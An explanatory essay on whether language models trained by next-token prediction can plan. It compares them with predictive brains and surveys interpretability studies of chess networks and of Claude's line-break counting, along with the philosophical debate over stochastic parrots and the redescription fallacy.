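# Is next-token prediction a form of planning? Language models compared with brains that predict their own movements

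## What next-token prediction is, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In the first stage of training, developers make the network predict each token, or small unit of text, in a vast body of text from the tokens before it, which is called next-token prediction. Many people conclude from this that language models cannot plan what they are going to write, or represent much beyond which words tend to occur together. Others answer that neuroscientists also describe the brain as predicting its next signals, including those that its own movements cause, and that nobody concludes from this that people cannot plan. Much of the disagreement depends on what "predicts the next token" means.

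### From text to probabilities

A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in and puts out, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn"). The set of all tokens is the vocabulary. Developers fix it before training the model, and it can contain on the order of 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

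Mathematically, a language model is a function, which Liu (2026) writes as p_θ in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. It takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary, which gives every token a probability, all adding up to 1. The subscript θ stands for the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

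A forward pass is one run of this function, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary simplified to four words. The network first produces a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax formula then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The forward pass ends with this probability distribution, before any word is chosen.

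A separate, much simpler procedure picks the token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the distribution first. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Changing the temperature does not change the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that the common belief that language models can only produce the average of the internet comes from confusing the distribution a model has learned with the samples that a particular setting draws from it.

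Suppose the draw gives "all". The software adds it to the text and runs a second forward pass on "So long and thanks for all". Now "the" gets a probability of 0.77. A model writes a paragraph or a program by repeating this cycle, which is called autoregressive generation. Each pass yields one token, but in the transformer, the most widely used design, the calculation at the newest position can use what the network has already computed at all the earlier positions.

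### What training adjusts

A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a model to improve. For next-token prediction it is a penalty, the loss, which training makes as small as possible. The loss for one token is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came),

with the natural logarithm. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave it 0.05, the loss is 3.0. A probability of 1 would cost nothing. The probabilities of all the other tokens matter only indirectly, since whatever the model spends on them is missing from the right one. A procedure named gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average loss, and the cycle repeats with more text.

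This first stage is pretraining. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position, and so the amounts can be very large: Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text behind its model Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens. A great variety of knowledge can lower the loss on such a corpus. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where a model that has the arithmetic or the literary fact will do better than one that has only the grammar. (A model that has memorised those exact strings will also do better, which is one reason why a low loss does not settle what a model has learned.)

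During pretraining, the model always gets the correct earlier tokens as its input, which is called teacher forcing. If it puts most of its probability on "the" where the text has "all", it still gets "all" as input for the next prediction. During generation there is no correct text, so the model continues from its own earlier tokens, good or bad.

Lowering the total next-token loss over a document is the same as raising the probability the model gives to the whole document. Suppose a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. The probability of the pair is the product, 0.025, and −log 0.025 is 3.69, the sum of the two separate losses. The same holds for a sequence of any length. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from this fact, which makes generating a document by repeated next-token prediction statistically equivalent to generating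 it in one piece. The equivalence is about probabilities and does not show what a real network, with limited size and limited data, learns from the objective.

### Training after pretraining

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training the same weights further. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, still with the token-by-token loss. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own response instead of matching a given one. A scorer rates the response, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's rankings of responses, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)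 describes. In mathematics and programming, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. The score can apply to the whole response, so an early token can become more or less probable depending on how the response turned out.

Current assistants therefore generate text as next-token predictors, but next-token prediction was only part of their training. Lin stresses that the later stages change the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter to an unchanged core. An experiment on a model that has only been through pretraining tests what next-token prediction can teach, whereas a finished assistant reflects a mixture of training methods, so any planning found in it may come from reinforcement learning.

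### Three meanings of "it predicts the next token"

The phrase can describe how developers trained a model, what the model puts out, or what happens inside it between input and output. One sentence is enough to pull these apart:

*It was raining, so she took an umbrella.*

Just before "an", the network's output is a list of probabilities in which "an" has, say, 0.4. Very different internal processes could produce that number. One network might have learned little more than that "an" follows "she took" in a certain share of texts, and more often when "raining" is nearby. Another might first work out that she probably took an umbrella, and then raise the probability of "an" because the article has to fit the noun. Both networks output one distribution for one token, and both could have come from the same pretraining. Only the second uses lookahead, which means working out something about a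 later token before the earlier one is chosen. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine or alter the network's internal activity.

A model's training objective can also differ from the way it produces text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares a model trained on the ordinary next-token loss with one whose loss covers several coming tokens at once. Both produce text one token at a time, as does a model trained with reinforcement learning. So we can't infer the objective from the fact that "an" appears before "umbrella", and we can infer little about the process, since a person typing the sentence also produces it letter by letter.

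*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as a clear spokesman for the "just next-token prediction" view. Shanahan wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". As a statement about output, this is hard to dispute. Shanahan did not mean it as a dismissal, and he added that it is noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that are new to the model. Dismissing LLMs as mere predictors requires a further inference, from their training or output to the process inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues also distinguish the "just next-token prediction" view from the claim, often made alongside it, that a model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without any knowledge of what they mean. A system could in principle predict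 words and still be sensitive to their meaning.

### The two claims

The first claim in dispute is that the next-token objective limits what a model can represent. The best argument for it concerns what training rewards. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, which compares one predicted distribution with one token, and teacher forcing guarantees that everything before that token is correct. At most positions a network can do well with local cues, and where those are enough, nothing in the training pushes it to work out where the text is going. On this argument, there is no reason to expect the finished model to represent where the text is going, however fluent its sentences are. Experiments lend this some support. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) discusses a route-finding puzzle on a simple graph, designed to expose short-sightedness, on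 which models trained with teacher forcing tend to exploit local shortcuts instead of learning to look ahead. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), goes further, tracing many core weaknesses of language models, including the accumulation of errors, to the objective itself. It reports that these failures persist as models and their training data grow.

The survey also takes up an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) that the most probable next token need not begin the most probable sequence. In the umbrella sentence, suppose "a" has a probability of 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely nouns, so that each two-word continuation has a probability of 0.06. Suppose "an" has a probability of 0.4 and is followed by "umbrella" nine times in ten, so that "an umbrella" has a probability of 0.36. This is a real problem for a procedure that always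 takes the top token, because it will choose "a" and miss the most probable pair. It is a weaker argument about representation, because the probabilities are all correct and random draws from them would produce "an umbrella" 36% of the time. Most of the 0.4 for "an" comes from the chance that "umbrella" follows. The argument about shortcuts is more serious because it concerns what the network learns.

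The second claim is that if the first were sound, a brain that predicts its next signals would be limited in the same way. The Transmitter's *Are brains and AI converging?* describes how the cerebellum, which works together with the cerebral cortex, predicts the sensory consequences of motor commands and learns from the errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* applies a broader theory to this debate, that much of what the brain learns comes from predicting the next piece of sensory data. An error of this kind is the difference between a forecast for the next moment and what arrived. It contains no term for next month's journey, yet people plan journeys. So, by this parity argument, learning to predict the next signal cannot by itself rule out planning.

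This argument removes one reason for thinking that no language model can plan, but it does not show that any of them does. Someone who holds the first claim can still reply by naming a relevant difference between brains and language models. Perhaps the obstacle is teacher forcing, which has no obvious counterpart in a moving animal. Perhaps it matters that a movement changes what the brain senses next, whereas the next word of a training text stays the same whatever the model predicted. Or brains may owe their planning to something other than prediction, such as learning from reward. Each of these replies replaces the simple version of the first claim, in which prediction alone was the obstacle, with a more specific one.

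Four questions lie underneath, and people on both sides often answer one of them as if it were another:

1. What would a perfect next-token predictor have to represent? It may be more than the writers of the text knew. In an example from AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, doctors can record the course of an unknown disease without understanding it, but someone who has to predict the next line of their notes needs some theory of the disease to do it well.
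2. What does training on next tokens actually teach a real network, which is finite, imperfect and free to use shortcuts?
3. What have researchers found inside trained models, and does any of it amount to planning?
4. How far does the comparison with the brain hold, given what neuroscientists know about how brains predict and how they control movement?

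## What counts as planning

Whether anything inside a language model amounts to planning depends on how much the word has to cover. Some researchers have used it for any detectable trace of a word that comes later in a text, while philosophers use it for the kind of arrangement that gets a traveller to the airport on time. Five notions are worth keeping apart, in rough order from weakest to strongest:

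1. *Readable activity*: an observer can read a later output off the system's internal activity at an earlier moment.
2. *Causal activity*: that activity also causes the later output, so removing or changing it changes the output.
3. *Latent planning*: the activity represents a later word or idea, and causes both that word and the words that lead up to it.
4. *Comparison of futures*: the system represents several possible futures, predicts with a model of the world how each would turn out, and acts on the one that best serves a goal.
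5. *Intention*: the system settles on a course of action and keeps to it over time, and this commitment restricts the options it considers afterwards.

### From a readable trace to latent planning

To find readable activity, researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts a given fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose a language model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. From the activity at "2", a probe could probably predict that "8" is coming. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example to argue that finding a future token with a probe is not enough to show planning. The model can continue the sequence without planning, by adding two to the last number at every step. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

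To show that activity is causal, researchers have to delete it, or replace it with activity from a different input (called patching), and check whether the later output changes. In the number sequence, altering a trace of "8" at the position of "2" may not change the output, because the model can still compute "8" once it has written "6". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls what a probe detects "planning-compatible representations" and what patching confirms "causally active planning sites". It reports that strong probe results do not in general come with causally active sites.

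Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions. Take a model that has read *n* tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept *t* that

- causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between (forward planning), and
- causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that *t* fits (backward planning).

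"The capital of Texas is Austin" probably meets only the forward condition. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model can predict the intervening "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. The representation would then help cause the model to write "Austin" without influencing the word before it. This is true whether the model computed "Austin" early for later use (pre-caching) or as a by-product of predicting the present token (leaving breadcrumbs).

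A model writing "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" can meet both conditions. If it represents "accountant" at the word "is", that representation can make "an" more probable than "a" and then lead to "accountant" itself. Researchers can test this by deleting the representation and checking whether "an" becomes less probable. Hanna and Ameisen report that this happens in some models, though they found little planning over longer distances.

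One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word that takes up two tokens. In that case, "an" is just the start of the word, and the model has planned nothing. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a different example: "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". To choose between "is" and "are", the model needs the result of the subtraction, and "is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit. This is a good answer for that sentence, but a very common phrase could still be a single unit, so each case needs its own test.

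A distance of one word is enough to meet the definition, and the model doesn't need to have considered any alternatives. "Accountant" may have been the only noun that became active.

### Comparing futures, and committing to one

Researchers on animal behaviour and reinforcement learning usually use "planning" to mean something close to comparing possible futures. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) break planning into requirements they can check inside a network. The network must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and evaluate them by predicting their consequences. The plans must also influence what the network does.

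Bush and colleagues applied this to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Looking ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. The researchers trained probes to read, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and changing the representations steered the network's play. In one example, the network's activity first traced a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Here one candidate route replaced another because of where the first led, whereas in the "accountant" example there may never have been an alternative.

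Intention adds persistence. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of intending to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves only the cab and the bus to consider. Bratman calls this role of existing plans a "filter of admissibility". If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally go and look for one at six. He also won't keep reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday unless something relevant changes, and Bratman treats this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention.

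On his account, people need commitments of this kind because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own other activities. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had earlier turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent. The agent's existing plans screen out incompatible options before it deliberates about them, but an override lets it consider those that matter enough. The override has to be sensitive enough to catch important changes, but not so sensitive that the plans no longer save any deliberation.

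Some philosophers doubt that commitment is a separate ingredient. Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now believes, with no general reason to stick to it if those beliefs turn out wrong. Bratman replies that reconsidering has drawbacks, so it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even when reconsidering would have led one to drop it.

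A system can compare futures without intending anything. A chess program that searches from scratch at every move may begin an attack and drop it a move later because another line now scores slightly higher. It compares options at each move but carries no decision over to the next. A person can also intend to be at work by nine without having compared any alternatives that morning. The two strongest levels are therefore partly independent.

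### Planning now, or using the results of earlier planning

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Someone can work out a good policy by careful planning and then follow it without planning again. So a system that seems to be looking ahead may be relying on planning done long before. For this reason, Bush and colleagues restrict their definition to planning at the moment of decision and exclude methods that use a model of the environment only during training.

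Neuroscientists make a similar distinction for animals. The brain can work out the value of an action from a model of its consequences, or it can reuse a value stored from past experience. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* explains that reuse saves effort but causes slips when the stored values are out of date. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes that the brain combines the two methods, simulating only the branches where further thought is likely to improve its choice and using stored values for the rest.

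Two studies of chess networks show how hard it can be to tell stored results from fresh lookahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, Stockfish would take about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates one after another. The researchers then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

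The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles that required finding the entire winning sequence. Stockfish solved 99.8%, and the earlier engine AlphaZero, using search, solved 95.6%. Memorisation cannot explain the result, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to approximate Stockfish's search, which they call amortised planning.

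The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one game, a small version of it could force checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. Both moves fell into the top category of winning chances, so its scoring did not favor the faster one. It also had no record of its earlier moves and could switch between winning lines without finishing any of them, sometimes letting a won game slip to a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose in such positions. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people often settle in advance on plans that guide what they do later, and that this sometimes means choosing one of several equally attractive options. The network evaluated each position very well but had no way to settle on one winning line in advance and follow it.

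"Without search" describes only the program around the network, not what happens during a forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a comparable network, the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token. They switched off the engine's search and chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not.

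In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To test whether the network chooses the knight move because of the rook's later move, Jenner and colleagues ran it on a slightly altered board where the knight move was no longer best, and copied the activity for a single square from that run into the original one. Across the puzzles, copying the activity for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, which have obvious roles, the most influential other square averaged only 0.55.

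They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network. So the activity represents a later move and affects the choice of the present one. This resembles the backward half of latent planning, because a later move shapes the one that prepares for it. It fits the forward half less well, because the network gets each new position as a fresh input, and the early representation of the rook move can bring that move about only through the position it helps to create.

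Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal ways to proceed. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it were weighing the lines against each other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, but grants that the results cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Lookahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network had "forgotten" and concluded that learned priors override lookahead.

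This version of Leela learned from the results of an earlier model's search, which is a form of planning, and in doing so it seems to have learned to look ahead when it chooses a move. A system's training history may suggest that it has a stored policy, but only tests on its internal activity can show whether it also works out consequences each time it acts.

### A stroke, a wasp, a commuter and a speaker

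The levels also distinguish human actions. A practised tennis stroke is mostly an absorbed policy, since the player has no time to compare returns while the ball is in the air. If she is aiming for the far corner and that aim shapes her footwork and backswing, the stroke also involves latent planning, because her representation of a later event shapes the steps leading up to it. If she decided before the point to attack her opponent's backhand and sticks to that when an easier shot turns up, she also has an intention.

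Philosophers often tell a story about a digger wasp that leaves its prey at the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the prey inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres in the meantime, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and it may do this many times. (Real wasps' behaviour varies more than the story suggests.) The routine provides for the wasp's young, but each step could be a response to the present situation alone. The state of the wasp's nervous system may help cause its next steps, and an observer who knew that state might well predict them. But the repetition is evidence that the wasp is not comparing possible futures, because a wasp that worked out consequences would have little reason to inspect the same burrow ten times.

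A commuter can drive a familiar route well out of habit, though she may have chosen it years ago by comparing several routes. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* explains that such habits are inflexible because they attach a value to an action based on past experience, without working out where the action leads now. Habit and planning produce the same drive on an ordinary workday, but the difference shows when a bridge closes, or when she sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds herself driving to the office. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes telling habit from planning as a central problem for research on animals, where behaviour that looks planned can come from other strategies. Even when she drives out of habit, the commuter intends to get to work, which rules out stopping for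 a long breakfast.

A speaker who says "an" before "accountant" needs some information about the next word, because the choice of article depends on that word's first sound. If she had already selected "accountant" and that made her say "an", she meets the definition of latent planning, just as a language model would. If "an accountant" is a fixed phrase for her, she may not meet it. If choosing an article is too small a thing to count as planning in the model, the same is true for the speaker. She may also be planning in a stronger sense, for instance if she brought up accountants to change the subject.

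### Is predicting a planner's next move planning?

Much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who were planning what to say. Ruoss and colleagues built a chess version of this situation, in which they trained one of their networks to predict which move the chess engine Stockfish would choose. They used the next-token loss, with a chess position in place of the earlier text and a move in place of the token. A network that predicts the moves well can also play chess by making the moves it predicts.

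The strongest argument that next-token prediction is not planning is that the predictor is trained for a different goal from the player's. Ruoss and colleagues mention Maia, a project that trained networks on 12 million human games to predict the moves of people at different levels of skill. When a beginner is about to lose a queen through carelessness, a good predictor of beginners has to give that blunder a high probability. Its training rewards agreement with the player, whether or not the player wins. On this view, any goal that organises the moves is the player's. Stockfish planned when it searched through possible continuations, but a network that reproduces the results of that search is no more planning than a printed table of good moves is.

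The best argument that next-token prediction is a form of planning starts from the fact that a network could not predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish from a table of memorized positions alone. Almost every game soon reaches positions that never occurred in training, and Stockfish's choice in them depends on what would happen several moves later. A network that keeps predicting that choice correctly must respond to something correlated with those consequences. If it does so by working through the possible continuations, it performs the operations that make up planning in the engine. A chess coach predicting a pupil's next move also has to think through the pupil's options, even if the coach only wants to guess correctly.

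The second argument depends on a condition that good predictions in new positions don't establish. They show that a network has learned more than a list, but it could make many of them using patterns that merely tend to accompany good moves. Only tests like Jenner and colleagues' can show whether it relies on such patterns. The first argument shows that a predictor need not share the planner's goals. It doesn't rule out that the predictor compares futures, because predicting a beginner's blunder may involve working out which dangers she will see and which she will miss. So a system could compare futures to predict a planner's moves without itself aiming to win.

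Whether a system is planning therefore depends on which level is meant. For Leela's network on a difficult puzzle, there is strong evidence of readable and causal activity, and suggestive evidence that it compares futures. The network has no intention in Bratman's sense, because none of its internal activity carries over from one move to the next. A language model could have a lasting commitment, because its activity at earlier positions stays available while it writes later ones. To demonstrate such a commitment, an experimenter would have to push the text towards a different ending and find that the model still brings it back to the original one.

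## Does the training objective settle what a system is?

A common argument that language models cannot plan does not depend on any experiment. It starts from how developers train them:

1. Developers trained the model to predict tokens.
2. A system can do or represent only what its training objective names.
3. So the model only predicts tokens.

Much of the public debate is about the first step. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper objects that predicting text is only one stage of training, and that critics coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for models whose training included little else. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports the usual reply that the later stages only add to a machine that runs on next-token prediction.

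Shanahan (2022) had already made a version of this reply in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He invents a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. After pretraining alone, a model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. After training on human feedback, it might continue with "well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, it is still a model of which words are likely to come next, but now skewed towards words that raters approve of. A critic could therefore rewrite the first step of the argument to mention approved tokens without much change to the conclusion. The argument depends on the second step, the claim that an objective sets the limits of what a system can do.

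### What the critics themselves argue

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define language models by their training on predicting strings of text. They conclude that the text a model generates has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They say this must be so because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Their argument depends on this data, which contains only the forms of language and not the meanings paired with them. It would be just as strong if developers kept the text and changed the objective. They also cite experimental evidence that models of the time passed some tests of language understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

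Shanahan's wording is closer to the three-step argument. He wrote that a "bare-bones" model, meaning the network without the chatbot software around it, doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. But his main reason is that the network can't check its words against anything outside the text. Nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, even though it contains that information.

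In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reductionist reading of his earlier paper. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use words like "belief". A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. He also regrets writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as".

One of his thought experiments even counts against the second premise. In it, developers skip pretraining and train a network on human approval alone. At first the raters see random strings of tokens and favour the few that happen to contain a phrase like "the cat". Shanahan argues that, given an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time, the network would end up with capabilities comparable to those of an ordinary language model. If two different objectives can lead to much the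 same network, we cannot tell what a network is from its objective alone.

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024) criticises proposals to replace human participants in experiments with language models. The first of six fallacies he lists is equating token prediction with human intelligence. His example is the prompt "Mao Zedong was". A model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text will probably continue it more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese. Lin concludes that the model has no opinion of Mao and merely models a distribution of token sequences. The example shows that the continuation depends on the training text, which would be true however much or little the network represents. Lin's other reason is that models have never had a body, senses or a social life, which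 also concerns what they have had access to. He grants that they go beyond memorisation and can infer the structure of a task.

### Why an objective is not a list of capacities

Taken literally, the second premise rules out too much. If it were true, a language model could not represent even whether a word is a noun, because the formula for the pretraining loss contains no terms for nouns, verbs or sentences. Few critics would accept that, and Bender and colleagues themselves treat what models learn about linguistic structure as an interesting question. A critic could adopt the weaker premise that a system represents only what helps with its objective, but that premise allows for planning wherever planning helps to predict text.

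Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call a closely related mistake the "Redescription Fallacy". This is the argument that a system cannot have some capacity because a simpler, less flattering description of its operations is also true. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. Likewise, it is true that a language model only predicts tokens, but this does not rule out a richer description of the same process.

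Such arguments are sometimes valid. Millière and Buckner accept them when there is evidence that a system of the kind described could not have the capacity. For example, older n-gram language models predict each word from only the last few, so a model limited to five words cannot take into account whether a subject ten words back was singular or plural. That limit follows from the description of an n-gram model, whereas "trained to predict the next token" implies no such limit because it leaves open what the network computes to make its prediction.

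Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a critic who reduces a language model to token prediction could go further and call it a mere number cruncher, since everything it does is arithmetic. The natural reason to stop at token prediction is that developers adjusted the model's numbers to predict tokens. But if that is the reason, later training matters as well. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started to improve it as a toy, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, the company has hardly changed the basic product to suit them, so Grzankowski and colleagues count it only as a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers have gone on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

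According to this argument about functions, a model that has only been pretrained is still a next-token predictor. But that matters less than it seems to, because even if predicting tokens is the model's only function, it may still be able to do other things. WD-40, for example, lubricates well, whatever its makers designed it for.

Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is that next-token prediction does not fully explain a model's behavior. A model trained to answer questions about baseball can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is worse at explaining how to whisk an egg than a model trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference. They compare the "just next-token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that they also had to study how genes work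 together in whole genomes and organisms. Similarly, knowing that a model produces its answer token by token does not explain why the answer is coherent.

The two models differ because they were trained on different texts, as a critic can point out, but this explanation still depends on what each network learned from its texts, which the objective doesn't specify. The example is weaker evidence that the networks contain anything sophisticated, because a huge table of memorised answers about baseball would also fail to answer questions about cooking.

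### Evolution and levels of optimization

Alexander argues that the deflationary view rests on a confusion between levels of optimization. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is thinking about arithmetic rather than either of those goals. A monk can even take a vow of celibacy, though evolution shaped his brain for having children. In Alexander's scheme, an outer process (evolution or an AI company) produces a learning algorithm, learning produces a model of the world and ways of thinking about it, and strange low-level machinery carries these out. "Next-token predictor" describes the learning algorithm, and critics are wrong to apply it to the thinking.

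Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off. In his own scheme, evolution corresponds to the company that designs the model, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of its next sensory input, which is where the parity argument begins. This mismatch barely weakens the case against the second premise, because the premise covers every objective and one counterexample is enough to refute it. A more serious problem is that evolution selects genes over many generations and never trains a brain. The person solving the equation learned arithmetic at school. A critic could limit the premise to learning within a single system, and then neither that person nor the monk would be a counterexample.

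Alexander also makes the stronger claim that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, as the inside of a human mind does. The comparison with evolution can't support this, because evolution produced both digger wasps and mathematicians, whose minds work very differently. Knowing that a process selects for reproduction therefore tells us little about how the animals it produces think.

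### How Claude decides where to break a line

Alexander's other example is about the internal workings of a trained language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction.

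A person can see when a line is nearly full. The model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens, without the number of characters in each. To predict a break, it has to estimate the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In the researchers' main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line.

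Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation. Several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate the character count together. Each roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The network stores the result as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. The curve keeps 150 possible counts further apart than a straight line would, without needing a separate dimension for each. Other heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that they respond when the count is just short of the limit. The network then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

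The researchers also tested whether the count affects the output. Deleting the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. By replacing the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line. They also constructed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting.

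This is strong evidence against the second premise, even in its restricted form. The network represents characters and line widths and does something close to subtraction, although none of these appears in the loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pretraining to make it an assistant, and that training could have contributed. But Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny pretrained models can place line breaks, and that earlier research found this ability in a model with only 70 million parameters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looked for the same kind of curve in another model and compared it with an ideal helix. The fit was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and training on the line-break task raised it only to 0.73.

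The finding doesn't bear directly on meaning, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the form of a text. Bender and colleagues could accept all of it and still hold that models have no access to what words mean. The finding is also limited evidence about planning. In the "aluminum" example, a representation of the coming word helps produce the line break before it, which resembles the backward half of latent planning. But the model could predict "aluminum" after the break without using the earlier representation, so the forward half would need a separate test.

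### What the objective can still tell us

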